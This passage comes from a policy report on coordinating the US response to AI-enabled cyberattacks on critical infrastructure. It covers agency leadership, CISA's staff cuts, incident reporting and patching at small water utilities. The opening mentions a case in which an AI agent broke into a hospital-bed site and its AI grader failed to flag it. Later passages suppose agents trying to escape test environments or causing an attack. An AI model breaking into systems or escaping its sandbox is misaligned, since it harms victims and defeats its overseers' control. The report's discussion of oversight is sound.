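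OpenAI's public list includes information that other labs would miss if reports were confidential. In the hospital-bed case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently mark the agent's behaviour as a problem. Grades can affect how a model behaves later, so other labs have good reason to check their own graders. They could do this within days of reading about the case, without knowing which website the agent had entered.

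Publication still has to wait until the victim has had time to fix the flaw. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Reports could go first to the victim and an agency in confidence. The lab could then publish a short account once the victim had fixed the flaw, or after a fixed period, such as 90 days, if the flaw remained. The lab could reasonably leave out the victim's name and the technique.

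California's expert report on frontier AI considered a public registry of AI incidents. The law firm FBM's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* likens this registry to systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals. In US aviation, airlines and other operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, and the board publishes its findings. Pilots and other staff can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days if no crime or accident was involved.

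The same division would suit AI agents. A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would count as an accident, with immediate notice to the victim and a public account later. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed would be a near miss, which a lab could report in confidence and without penalty. The comparison is weaker when it comes to detection, because a pilot who reports a near miss usually saw it happen, whereas a lab may have to search billions of test runs to find one. Confidentiality would encourage labs to report the near misses they find, but the rules would also have to require labs to search for them.

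## Who should lead, in normal times and in a major attack?

CISA is the best candidate to coordinate the network in normal times, because US law already gives it that job and it works with every sector. In a major attack, someone above CISA would have to settle disputes, because CISA cannot give orders to the FBI, the Pentagon or the Department of Energy. In 2026, however, the White House has given much of the new work on AI to the Treasury, the NSA and a task force in which CISA has no visible part.

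### Who has which authority

| Body | Where its authority comes from | What it leads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Homeland security law | Protection of infrastructure across sectors, help for victims | Power to direct other agencies in a crisis |
| Treasury | EO 14409 and its older role with financial firms | Forming Gold Eagle | A mission to coordinate other industries |
| NSA | EO 14409 and its intelligence mission | Deciding which models are covered frontier models | Power to make developers share a model |
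| National Cyber Director | A 2021 law | Advice to the president, national cyber strategy | Command of other agencies' operations |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | The Commerce Department | Voluntary testing of models with their developers | Power to require tests |
| Sector agencies | Federal law and presidential policy | One industry each, such as Energy for power | Reach beyond that industry |
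| Super Intelligence Force | A charter it adopted in October 2026 | Plans for AI-enabled threats, contact with labs and operators | New legal powers |

Several of these jobs overlap. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CISA, the Treasury and the NSA are jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests under EO 14409. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's taskforce also tests models for national security risks, so a lab could get two different results for the same model. Gold Eagle also has several leaders, since three agencies run it under the White House, according to CDO Magazine.

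Incident reporting could cause more trouble. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a water company will report a serious break-in to CISA. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If a lab's agent broke into the water company, the company's report would go to CISA and the lab's to Michael's system. Neither would have all the information unless somebody connected the two reports.

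Some duplication is useful, since a second agency may catch what the first one misses. The bigger problem is work that nobody has clearly been assigned, such as turning the result of a model test into advice for a plant manager. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to infrastructure, argue that who leads matters less than whether the leader has clear goals, authority and accountability. A new title achieves little without these, they write in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026).

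### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

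Its charter directs it to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. The force must also report on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, then recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. It adopted the charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. At that meeting, it also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September.

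That week the force's leaders warned the labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a lab that reported late.

A group this senior can bring together the Pentagon, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, and its chair can take a dispute directly to the president. It is less well suited to daily work with thousands of operators. Yet Trump also wants it to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), which is close to CISA's existing job.

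None of the officials named in these accounts comes from CISA, and in early November Geller found the agency still missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts reasonably expect its absence to hamper the task force's work with operators. CISA has regional staff who visit plants, a standing forum for planning with companies, and contacts at the information sharing centres. A task force without these would have to find out whom to call at a few thousand utilities, and the utilities would have to decide whether to trust it.

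CISA may be helping out of public view, and Cairncross can speak for civilian cybersecurity inside the group. But an operator that has worked with CISA for years cannot tell from the public accounts whether to keep calling the same people there. The White House could fix this with little effort by giving CISA's director a seat and putting the agency in charge of the force's contact with operators.

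### Treasury or CISA?

The Treasury's claim to lead rests mainly on its ties to the banks, some of which had early experience with the new models. JPMorganChase got access to Claude Mythos Preview about eight weeks before the president signed EO 14409. A clearinghouse backed by a powerful cabinet member can also probably get staff and attention more easily than one run by an agency inside another department.

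But experience with large banks is a poor guide to industries such as water, which have fewer engineers and patch more slowly, and working with water plants is outside the Treasury's mission. Even banks may be reluctant to show the Treasury a serious flaw, because one of their main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of it and could penalise them.

CISA has the broader mandate. It coordinates protection across all 16 sectors and manages eight of them itself, as CyberScoop notes. It also knows many of the software makers and researchers who have to agree on a patch.

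The argument against having CISA lead is that it has been weakened. The agency has lost roughly a third of its staff under Trump and has scaled back its help to operators, according to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said the cuts made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source considered many of the remaining staff experienced but less free than before to work with industry or across agencies. Two other people told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos. The National Cyber Director's office led the early calls, which CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined.

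Andersen insisted in June that CISA was ready to play a leading part in carrying out EO 14409, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, worried in its *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the agency might build programmes that were "administratively complete" but did not work well in practice. Gold Eagle will be a good test of this concern once somebody publishes how many flaws it has helped to fix.

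CISA has not yet had a Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analysis company Palantir, and the Senate scheduled his hearing for November 19. That month CISA also gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

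CISA's losses are a stronger argument for rebuilding it than for moving its work elsewhere. If the Treasury took over, it would have to hire people who know power, water and hospitals, and those people would need time to earn operators' trust. Rehiring at CISA would probably be quicker. Until CISA is rebuilt, the Treasury could keep leading on finance and use its political influence to support Gold Eagle, while CISA deals with operators in every other sector.

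### The other federal candidates

The NSA probably understands foreign hackers better than any other agency in the network. It can compare what a new model does in a test with evidence, much of it secret, of what hostile governments are trying to do. This makes it a good judge of which models are dangerous.

The agency would be a poor public leader. Its secrecy makes its advice hard to use, as operators found with its December warning about cryptography. Its spying work also gives it a reason to leave software flaws unfixed, so software makers may hesitate to report them to it. The agency could avoid both problems by passing its findings to CISA and letting CISA deal with companies.

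The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a civilian body that already works with labs, and it has no spying mission that could benefit from unfixed flaws. But it belongs to a standards agency with no experience of running an emergency response. It could be the labs' technical contact in normal times and publish the methods behind unclassified tests, while the NSA keeps the classified ones.

The National Cyber Director is better placed to settle disputes between agencies. The office is close to the president, and because it doesn't inspect plants or arrest hackers, it has fewer responsibilities of its own to protect. It showed in the spring that it could bring companies and agencies together quickly. But the director can't give orders to the FBI or the NSA and has no field staff to send to a damaged plant. If the office took over daily coordination, it would need to duplicate much of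 what CISA already has.

A sector agency has a good claim to lead when an attack stays within its industry. The Department of Energy should lead on a problem that affects only the grid, because it knows which substations matter and has emergency powers over power companies. Its claim weakens once the attack also reaches banks or hospitals.

### Could the operators lead themselves?

Some of the largest operators have stopped waiting for the government to decide who should lead. In February 2026, nine companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI): AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. They want it to be a central point for planning and crisis management across sectors, according to HSToday's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) Launches to Strengthen National Resilience*.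 It grew out of a working group of energy, finance and telecommunications executives. Utility Dive reports that the cuts at CISA and the loss of a legal framework for private meetings with officials helped push the companies to form it.

The alliance has an 18-month plan in four parts:

- mapping how sectors depend on one another;
- writing a protocol for a national emergency that hits many sectors at once;
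- helping the government to act against attackers, including by sharing more information;
- advising on laws and regulations.

The first two parts fill a gap in existing plans. A phone company needs electricity, a power company needs phone lines to coordinate a restart, and both need banks to pay suppliers. Each industry may have a good plan that assumes the other two are working. Michele Guido, ACI's executive director, says that the country has plans for continuity of government but asks "what does continuity of critical infrastructure look like?" The companies that own the equipment are best able to answer that question.

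Companies have a weaker case for taking command. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, welcomes the industry alliance but points out that an industry group without federal oversight lacks government intelligence and immunity from antitrust law. The government has since restored a way to hold private meetings, and the 2015 sharing law exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information. But an agreement about whose service to restore first may still fall outside both.

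ACI is also limited by its membership, since none of its nine founders is an AI lab or runs a water system or a hospital. Its leaders want members with the resources to contribute to projects, although they also plan to consult small utilities, which often have a lot of practice handling crises. If electricity is scarce, somebody has to decide whether a hospital or a bank's data centre gets it, and the public has no way to hold nine companies responsible for that choice. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health industry's information sharing centre, says operators would be confused if ACI duplicated or bypassed centres like his.

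ACI is therefore most useful as a planner. It has already begun working with CISA to extend the agency's response playbooks to cover several sectors, which seems a better use of it than replacing the government.

### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

Frontier labs have no federal sector agency of their own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* applies a framework CISA proposed for deciding what counts as a sector. The criteria are whether the assets form a coherent group, whether losing them would do grave damage, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether the industry would benefit from better coordination.

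AI probably meets the test of damage, or soon will. Many banks, hospitals and agencies depend on models built by a few companies, so one compromised model could cause failures in several industries at once. Data centres are also physical targets, and Iran attacked Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, according to ARI, so a long blackout could shut down AI services too.

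A designation would bring practical help, often for free. CyberScoop lists incident response, plans for staying in operation, security software and real-time intelligence on threats. The industry would also get a lead agency and a formal way to coordinate with the government. For a lab worried about the theft of its model weights, intelligence about who is trying to steal them may be the most valuable benefit.

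However, ARI defines the sector very broadly, including frontier labs, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A chip factory and a lab face different threats, and many data centre companies already belong to the information technology sector. This makes it harder to argue that AI is one coherent group.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to gain this status one day, either in a new sector or an existing one. But he predicts that agencies will fight over which should lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments now have prominent roles in AI policy. Similar campaigns for space systems have struggled to get every agency to agree on a lead. Bob Kolasky, another former official, warns that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function, so gaining the status would not ensure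 that a sector works well.

A quicker option is for CISA's director to use ANCHOR-CI to add the frontier labs to the information technology sector. This would include them in crisis planning within weeks, without requiring the rest of the government to agree on a new set of sectors. If the labs then needed rules or services that the sector couldn't provide, the case for a separate sector would be much clearer. ARI also wants Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI infrastructure, which joining an existing sector would not achieve.

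### The first hours of a major attack

A hypothetical attack shows where leadership would matter. At 6 a.m. on a Monday in January, an attacker uses AI agents to exploit an unknown flaw in remote-access software. By 7 a.m., power companies in two states can't monitor their substations, a large bank can't process card payments and a mobile network is dropping calls, but each company sees only its own failure.

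The power companies have to report within an hour, so the government may hear from them by 8 a.m. The bank has until 7 p.m. on Tuesday, 36 hours in all, to tell its regulator. Somebody has to notice early that the incidents are parts of one attack. That could be an analyst at an information sharing centre, or CISA if companies call it without waiting for their deadlines.

In a major attack, no single official declares a national cyber emergency. The decisions below are made under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, a law Congress passed in 2021, and the Federal Power Act.

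| Decision | Who makes it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is a "significant cyber incident", level 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 5 | Federal agencies together | A joint response group |
| Declaration of a significant incident | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director | CISA coordinates help to victims and can draw on a reserve fund |
| Grid security emergency | President | The energy secretary can give power companies emergency orders, for up to 15 days at a time |

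Only the last of these lets an official give orders to private companies, and it covers only the power grid. The bank and the mobile network would not be under a similar order, even if the power companies couldn't restart without them.

The joint group is the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Under the 2016 plan, senior officials on the National Security Council can call for one, or any two of the main agencies can request it. The government must form one if the attack affects a company listed as one whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Within the group, the FBI leads the search for the attacker, CISA leads assistance to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence work. The sector agencies for the affected industries also join, which here would be the Departments of Energy, the Treasury and Homeland Security.

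This division works well as long as the leaders agree. Suppose that at 10 a.m. CISA wants every company to switch off the remote-access software. The Department of Energy objects that power companies need it to restart distant substations, and the FBI wants one infected server left running so that it can watch the attacker. All three positions are reasonable, but the plan leaves each agency's authority as it was, so none can overrule the others. The question goes to the National Security Council, and the agents keep spreading while it decides.

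Andrew Faulhaber's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by CSIS in July 2026, identifies a gap in command. CISA is the national coordinator, but Faulhaber writes that it "lacks clear authoritative powers" over other agencies in a crisis. He recommends a lead with more authority, such as CISA. He also thinks the government has coordinated poorly in recent smaller attacks, but he does not name them, so his judgement is hard to check.

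Even if CISA had the power to command, the FBI and the Pentagon might not accept orders from an agency inside another department, particularly one that has lost so many staff. The president could instead decide in advance that CISA runs the response and that the National Cyber Director settles disputes between civilian agencies during the first 72 hours, unless the president overrules the decision. The Department of Energy would keep its emergency powers over the grid. In the example, one phone call could then settle the dispute, and power companies might keep remote access to a few essential substations while everyone else switched it off.

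Clayton's position also needs clarifying. He is director of national intelligence, and his office leads on intelligence in the response group. He also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which is drawing up plans for AI-enabled threats. In an attack by AI agents, officials would have to know whether the force advises the group, directs it or takes no part in the response. The force's recommendations would be a good place to settle that.

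### If the phones and networks fail

An attack on several sectors could cut off the people who have to respond to it from each other. CSIS therefore recommends a physical operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies, and state and local governments would work side by side. They could make decisions there even if email and video calls failed. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative could be the starting point, though CSIS thinks it is now too small for a crisis of this size.

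The centre in Washington would still need a way to reach operators. CSIS counts over 7,000 power plants in the continental United States, spread across three separate grids, and the centre could not contact them one by one. It would need to contact the organisations that balance power across each region, which would pass instructions to the plants. CISA runs services that give emergency calls priority on crowded phone networks, but if those networks failed, people would depend on satellite phones and radio.

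To prepare these channels, an operator should have a printed list of contacts and a backup radio with a trained user. It also needs a way to check that an order is real, because attackers already break in through deceptive phone calls and could use AI to imitate an official's voice. A simple rule, such as calling back on a number from the printed list, would stop most false orders to shut down a plant. It would also delay real orders by a few minutes, but the added security is usually worth the delay.

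### What a lab could be asked to do

The response group could ask each frontier lab to search its records for accounts connected with the attack and close them, or keep watching them if the FBI prefers. It could also ask labs to preserve the evidence and warn one another, so that an attacker who loses access to one service can't continue on another. Cilluffo and Sellers want rules that require labs to do both. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, labs have no account to close, but they could still help analyse the malicious code and write an emergency patch.

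In their open letter of August 27, the labs also propose giving defenders their most capable models for incident response during major attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This would help a power company trying to understand unfamiliar code at noon on Monday. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its easiest access tier within two days, so a company that applied then could wait until Wednesday. Labs would have to approve the likely responders in advance and agree on who can switch on the extra access.

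Responders also shouldn't depend completely on a model they reach over the internet, because the same blackout could cut their connection or shut down the lab's data centre. Cilluffo and Sellers similarly argue that operators that use AI in their plants must be able to keep essential services running, and restore them, when an AI system fails or has to be disconnected.

If a lab's own agent caused the attack, the lab would be the best source of help and also a subject of the investigation. The group would need the lab's engineers because they know how to stop the agent and what it was trying to do. But the FBI should take its own copy of the records at the start, and the lab should not decide alone what to tell the victims.

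Nearly all of this would be voluntary. CSIS notes that private companies do not have to cooperate with the government except under some regulations, contracts and emergency powers. A written agreement, made in normal times, could at least settle which services each lab will provide, who may ask for them, and who pays.

### What exercises have found

Public evidence on how this would work comes from a few exercises, and the published accounts cover who took part in more detail than how well they did. Mastercard's *cyber experts unite testing a team approach to a cyberattack* describes a 2024 exercise in which specialists led by CISA played hackers from a fictional country while company teams defended a network. In a nearby room, company representatives worked on a strategic response with CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Energy, the National Cyber Director's office and the information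 sharing centres for finance, communications and energy. This arrangement is close to what the response group would need in a real attack.

The executives who later formed ACI found in their annual exercises that their plans for a severe hurricane were not very useful when several emergencies happened at once. A hurricane damages one region, so companies elsewhere can send crews and equipment. In a nationwide cyberattack, those companies need the same people at home. Ben Flatgard, ACI's chairman, said that such a crisis "stretches our capacity really thin". This is the participants' own account, but it is believable, and it is a reason to decide before an attack which sites would get scarce experts first.

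CISA also holds a large national exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years, and CSIS wants the government to keep bringing in important companies. In May 2026 a group of trade associations, including the Cyber Threat Alliance and the community bankers' association ICBA, asked for structured cooperation between government, infrastructure sectors and frontier labs, partly to inform response protocols, according to ICBA. A joint exercise would be a good start. It should include at least two labs and a small water utility, switch off the participants' phones and email after the first hour, and give the agencies a dispute that only one person can settle.

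## Do agencies and small operators have the capacity?

Neither CISA nor most small operators have enough people for the work a national network would give them. CISA had about 2,200 employees in June 2026, roughly a third fewer than in late 2024, and has only begun to rebuild. Many small water systems have no cybersecurity staff of their own, so a faster warning or a better patch helps them only if someone else does part of the work.

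### CISA's staff and budget

Published counts of CISA's staff losses differ partly because they mix people who left the agency with people who were only temporarily off work. A furlough during a government shutdown does not end anyone's job. People who accept a resignation offer do leave, but they may first spend months on paid leave, when they still appear on the payroll.

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) takes its figures for September and March from federal personnel records. MeriTalk (2026) gives a count for December 2025. The latest figure is an estimate that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave Congress, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026).

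| Date | CISA employees |
|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 3,395 |
| End of September 2025 | 3,178 |
| December 2025 | 2,389 |
| End of March 2026 | 2,285 |
| June 2026 | About 2,200 |

The figure for September 2025 doesn't reflect most of the staff losses. That June, a CISA employee estimated that about 1,000 colleagues had already resigned or gone on administrative leave, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). Many of them were probably still on the payroll in September and off it by December.

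The Department of Homeland Security then went without funding from February 14 to April 30, 2026. CISA had about 2,400 employees when the shutdown began, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026). About 2,200 remained in June, so the shutdown accounts for a net loss of roughly 200. Just after the shutdown, Mullin blamed it for leaving CISA "down 1,100 people", but about 1,000 had already gone by December 2025. They had quit, lost their jobs or moved to other agencies (65 of them involuntarily), Cybersecurity Dive reported in January.

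CISA has not published a clear count of its vacancies. Madhu Gottumukkala, then its acting director, gave no number when a congressman asked for one in January, according to Government Executive (2026). CISA had 3,732 funded positions, and by a rough estimate about 340 were empty in September 2024 and about 1,450, or 39%, in March 2026. Mullin gave a lower figure, 3,400, for the number of people CISA can hire, which would make the number of vacancies in June about 1,200.

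CISA's budget has fallen much less than its staff. Congress gave the agency $2.87 billion for the 2025 fiscal year and $2.61 billion for 2026, a cut of 9%. For 2027 the administration has asked for $2.49 billion, which is $118 million less than Congress provided for 2026. The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA* puts the proposed cut at more than $700 million, while AFCEA, an association for defence technology professionals, puts the net reduction at about $385 million after transfers and adjustments.

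### Which services shrank, and why

CISA lost staff who worked on regional outreach, infrastructure security and strategic planning, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). One employee said cuts to programmes and contracts had "significantly reduced" the technical services the agency could deliver. Doug Levin, who runs an information sharing group for schools, said some state and regional offices no longer had anyone available to help. Errol Weiss of the health industry's sharing centre predicted that CISA would struggle to coordinate support for hospitals in a crisis. By May the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it was not among the agencies with initial access to Claude Mythos Preview, Axios reported.

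Most of this evidence is testimony from CISA's partners and unnamed employees, and even before the cuts, some experts doubted how well the agency protected infrastructure. In a letter from the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026), House Democrats asked GAO to investigate because "little is known" about the cuts' effect on CISA's services. In June, Senator Mark Warner had asked CISA for data that would be more informative than headcount, namely how many scans, assessments and incident responses each region had provided since 2023 and how long requests took.

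The 2027 budget request would cut CISA further. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency would carry out about 60% fewer penetration tests, in which experts try to break into an operator's network to find its weak points. The cut of up to 240 tests implies that about 160 would remain. It would save $19.3 million, or about $80,000 a test. CISA would also lose 71 of the field advisers who visit utilities and local governments, and gain 53 state coordinators, 50 of them junior. A programme that runs intrusion sensors on operators' networks would shrink by 75%, which CISA says better technology makes possible.

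Gottumukkala defended the earlier cuts by saying that CISA had "sharpened its mission", and told Congress that the agency was keeping what worked and ending duplication. CISA similarly says that closing its outreach and partnerships division would free resources for its role as national coordinator (MeriTalk). The administration also considers some tasks, such as school safety, the states' job.

The losses also have a political reason, as Republicans have complained for years that CISA's work against online disinformation singled out conservatives. But this can explain only a small part of them, because the election security programme that the 2027 budget would end has 14 people, while the agency has lost about 1,200. The argument about duplication is also weaker for field advisers than for headquarters offices, because a small waterworks usually has nobody else to call.

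### Hiring people back

The administration has partly changed course. In March 2026 Nick Andersen, who had become CISA's acting director the month before, planned to hire more than 300 people. In June Mullin raised the goal to about 600, which would bring the agency's staff to 2,800. White House budget director Russell Vought was open to the idea, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026).

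Cybersecurity Dive reported that by September about 250 people had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date. Andersen's first priority was the three divisions that handle cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. Regional advisers came next, along with the overworked offices that process things like security clearances. If all 250 started and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,450 employees, slightly more than in December 2025.

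Reaching 2,800 will take much longer. Mullin expected it to take 12 months or more from the day the Senate confirms a director, according to MeriTalk (2026). The nominee, Michael LoSapio, did not have his hearing until November 19, so the end of 2027 is an optimistic estimate. Matishak (2026) reports in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* that he promised senators an analysis of the agency's gaps but did not commit to a larger budget. CISA has also scheduled a yearlong review of its services, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

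The 2027 budget request for CISA includes 2,865 positions, enough for the 2,800 people in the hiring plan, but funds only 2,528 full-time years of work. Without more money from Congress, CISA could not keep 2,800 people at work all year.

New employees will not immediately replace the ones who left. Jeff Greene, a former senior CISA official, said almost everyone he knew who had left was earning more and working fewer hours, so few are likely to return. In June, five of the ten regional directors were in acting roles. But John Zangardi, a former chief information officer of the department, said morale had recovered under Andersen (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*).

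### What states and cities lost

The Multi-State ISAC used federal money to give state and local governments threat information, training and technical help. Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor, ended that funding. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reports that she also barred states and localities from using federal grants to pay for membership. A town could still use a grant to buy a firewall.

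The centre still exists and now relies on membership fees. Its pilot with OpenAI may produce useful tools, but does not pay for a town's membership. CISA tells states and localities that need help to contact its regional teams. Those teams are a partial replacement at best, since they lost staff too, and a regional adviser cannot watch hundreds of local networks for intruders. Warner, a Democrat, has introduced a bill to restore the funding.

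Mullin told Congress that CISA could manage with fewer people if the savings went to states and cities. That could work, but CyberScoop found no proposal from the administration to move the money. The main federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity lapsed in 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 2026.

### Why operators cannot simply patch

In the last week of July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. News From The States' *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for New Hampshire’s water suppliers* (2026) reports that the US government tentatively blamed Iran. In recent years, attacks have forced dozens of utilities to disconnect systems, work by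 hand or suspend billing, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026).

Many security flaws have no fix to install. *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on research that also found hundreds of industrial water controllers open to the internet. The 42% is a share of flaws, not of unprotected water systems, but it limits what faster patching can achieve. A manufacturer may have stopped supporting a controller that still runs a pump well, and replacing the controller costs far more than updating it.

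Operators also have incomplete lists of their equipment. Contractors may have connected most of those exposed controllers without the utilities' knowledge, for example to do maintenance from home. A utility alerted to such a controller may reply in good faith that it has none online.

Even with a patch and a good list, the operator has to choose when to stop the machine. A pump can be off for an hour if the storage tank is full. A hospital may have to wait until no patient needs a device, and a treatment process that runs day and night may never have a convenient time to stop. The supplier often has to approve the update first, because an unapproved change could void the warranty or make the machine behave unpredictably.

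Many community banks run their accounts on software from outside suppliers and must wait for those suppliers to patch it. But one supplier's patch may protect hundreds of banks at once. Water systems rarely have this advantage, because each plant has its own mix of pumps, controllers and wiring.

The number of small operators makes all of this harder. About 91% of the roughly 50,000 community drinking water systems, or about 45,500, serve small and rural communities, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). GAO's total of 153,000 is higher because it also includes places such as schools and campsites with their own supply. If CISA still did 400 penetration tests a year, all on small water systems, it would need more than a century to test all 45,500.

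### One alert at a small water utility

Suppose a town's water utility has one IT contractor, who works eight hours every Tuesday. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, CISA sends an urgent alert about a flaw in a common pump controller. Suppose also that the supplier has an update ready two weeks after the contractor calls. The hours below are invented.

| Day | What the contractor does | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
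| Tuesday, day 4 | Reads the alert | ½ |
| Tuesday, day 4 | Visits three pump stations and finds the affected controller | 5 |
| Tuesday, day 4 | Disconnects it from the internet | 1 |
| Tuesday, day 4 | Calls the supplier and arranges for staff to check the pump by hand | 1½ |
| Tuesday, day 18 | Tests the update on a spare controller | 6 |
| Tuesday, day 25 | Stops the pump, installs the update, checks it and reconnects | 6 |

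The contractor does 20 hours of work, but the repair takes 25 days. If attackers have an exploit six hours after the alert, they can reach the controller for more than three and a half days, from 10 p.m. on Friday until 2:30 p.m. on Tuesday. Nearly all of that time passes before anyone reads the alert.

Disconnecting the controller ends the immediate danger, but a town employee then has to check the pump in person. At an hour a day, the checks will have taken 21 hours by day 25, slightly more than the contractor spent on the repair. If the flaw has no fix, the daily visits continue until the town buys a new controller or finds a safer way to connect the old one.

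The contractor could not keep this up for long. Eight hours a week gives the contractor about 35 hours a month. The plant in the earlier example had 12 patches a quarter, and at that rate, four such alerts a month would take 80 hours. Installing several updates together would save some time, but probably not enough.

The town could avoid most of the risk without patching faster. Suppose a regional service already has a list of the town's equipment, reads the alert at 4:15 p.m. on Friday and phones the employee on duty. That employee disconnects the controller from the internet by 6 p.m., four hours before the exploit exists. The contractor can then install the update on the same slow schedule. This requires an accurate list and an employee who answers the phone and has permission to disconnect the controller.

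### Tools, grants and temporary staff

Section 2(c) of EO 14409 tasks CISA with getting defensive tools to small operators. Without new money, CISA's reduced staff must absorb the work, the operators must pay for the tools, or labs must subsidise access. There seem to be no published figures on how many operators have received a tool this way.

In the water example, an AI assistant could save at most two of the 20 hours by reading the alert and dealing with the supplier. The contractor spends the other 18 at the pump stations or working on a controller. A hospital or bank would gain more, because its staff can update most office computers remotely and an assistant could help them decide which to update first. Section 2(c) is therefore likely to help least at the plants with the oldest equipment.

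The US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists for terms of about two years, could fill some of CISA's vacancies. Greene warned that normal federal hiring is so slow that CISA might not benefit for a long time. Temporary specialists would suit a job such as building software to sort vulnerability reports. They would be less suited to regional advising, because advisers need time to earn a plant manager's trust and a temporary hire would leave soon after earning it.

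Grants work well for things a utility buys once, such as a replacement controller or a safer remote connection. They work less well for salaries, especially when Congress extends the programme for only months at a time. A town cannot responsibly hire a security specialist if the funding may end in the autumn. The government could get more from the same sum by letting towns spend it on shared services, including membership of the Multi-State ISAC.

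### Sharing people

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees once holidays and illness are included. No small utility can afford that, but a hundred of them could share it. If each employee cost $150,000 a year and the software another $250,000, which are rough, invented prices, the service would cost $1 million a year, or $10,000 for each utility. Covering all 45,500 small and rural systems at that rate would cost about $455 million a year, equal to 17% of CISA's 2026 budget, so national coverage would probably need a federal or state programme.

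States are well placed to run such services because they already oversee local water systems and could negotiate one contract for all of them. California's AI Cyber Defense Program should be judged, like any federal scheme, by how many small operators have someone to call for help outside working hours. CISA could help by using its new authority to form regional groups of operators. Andersen said that CISA's Boston and Kansas City offices probably face different concerns and should be able to bring people together locally.

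Geller (2026) notes in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural water utilities are among the country's most vulnerable operators. In August 2026 the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, launched the Water Watch Center (Water Online, *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System*). It offers small utilities free round-the-clock monitoring and help during an attack.

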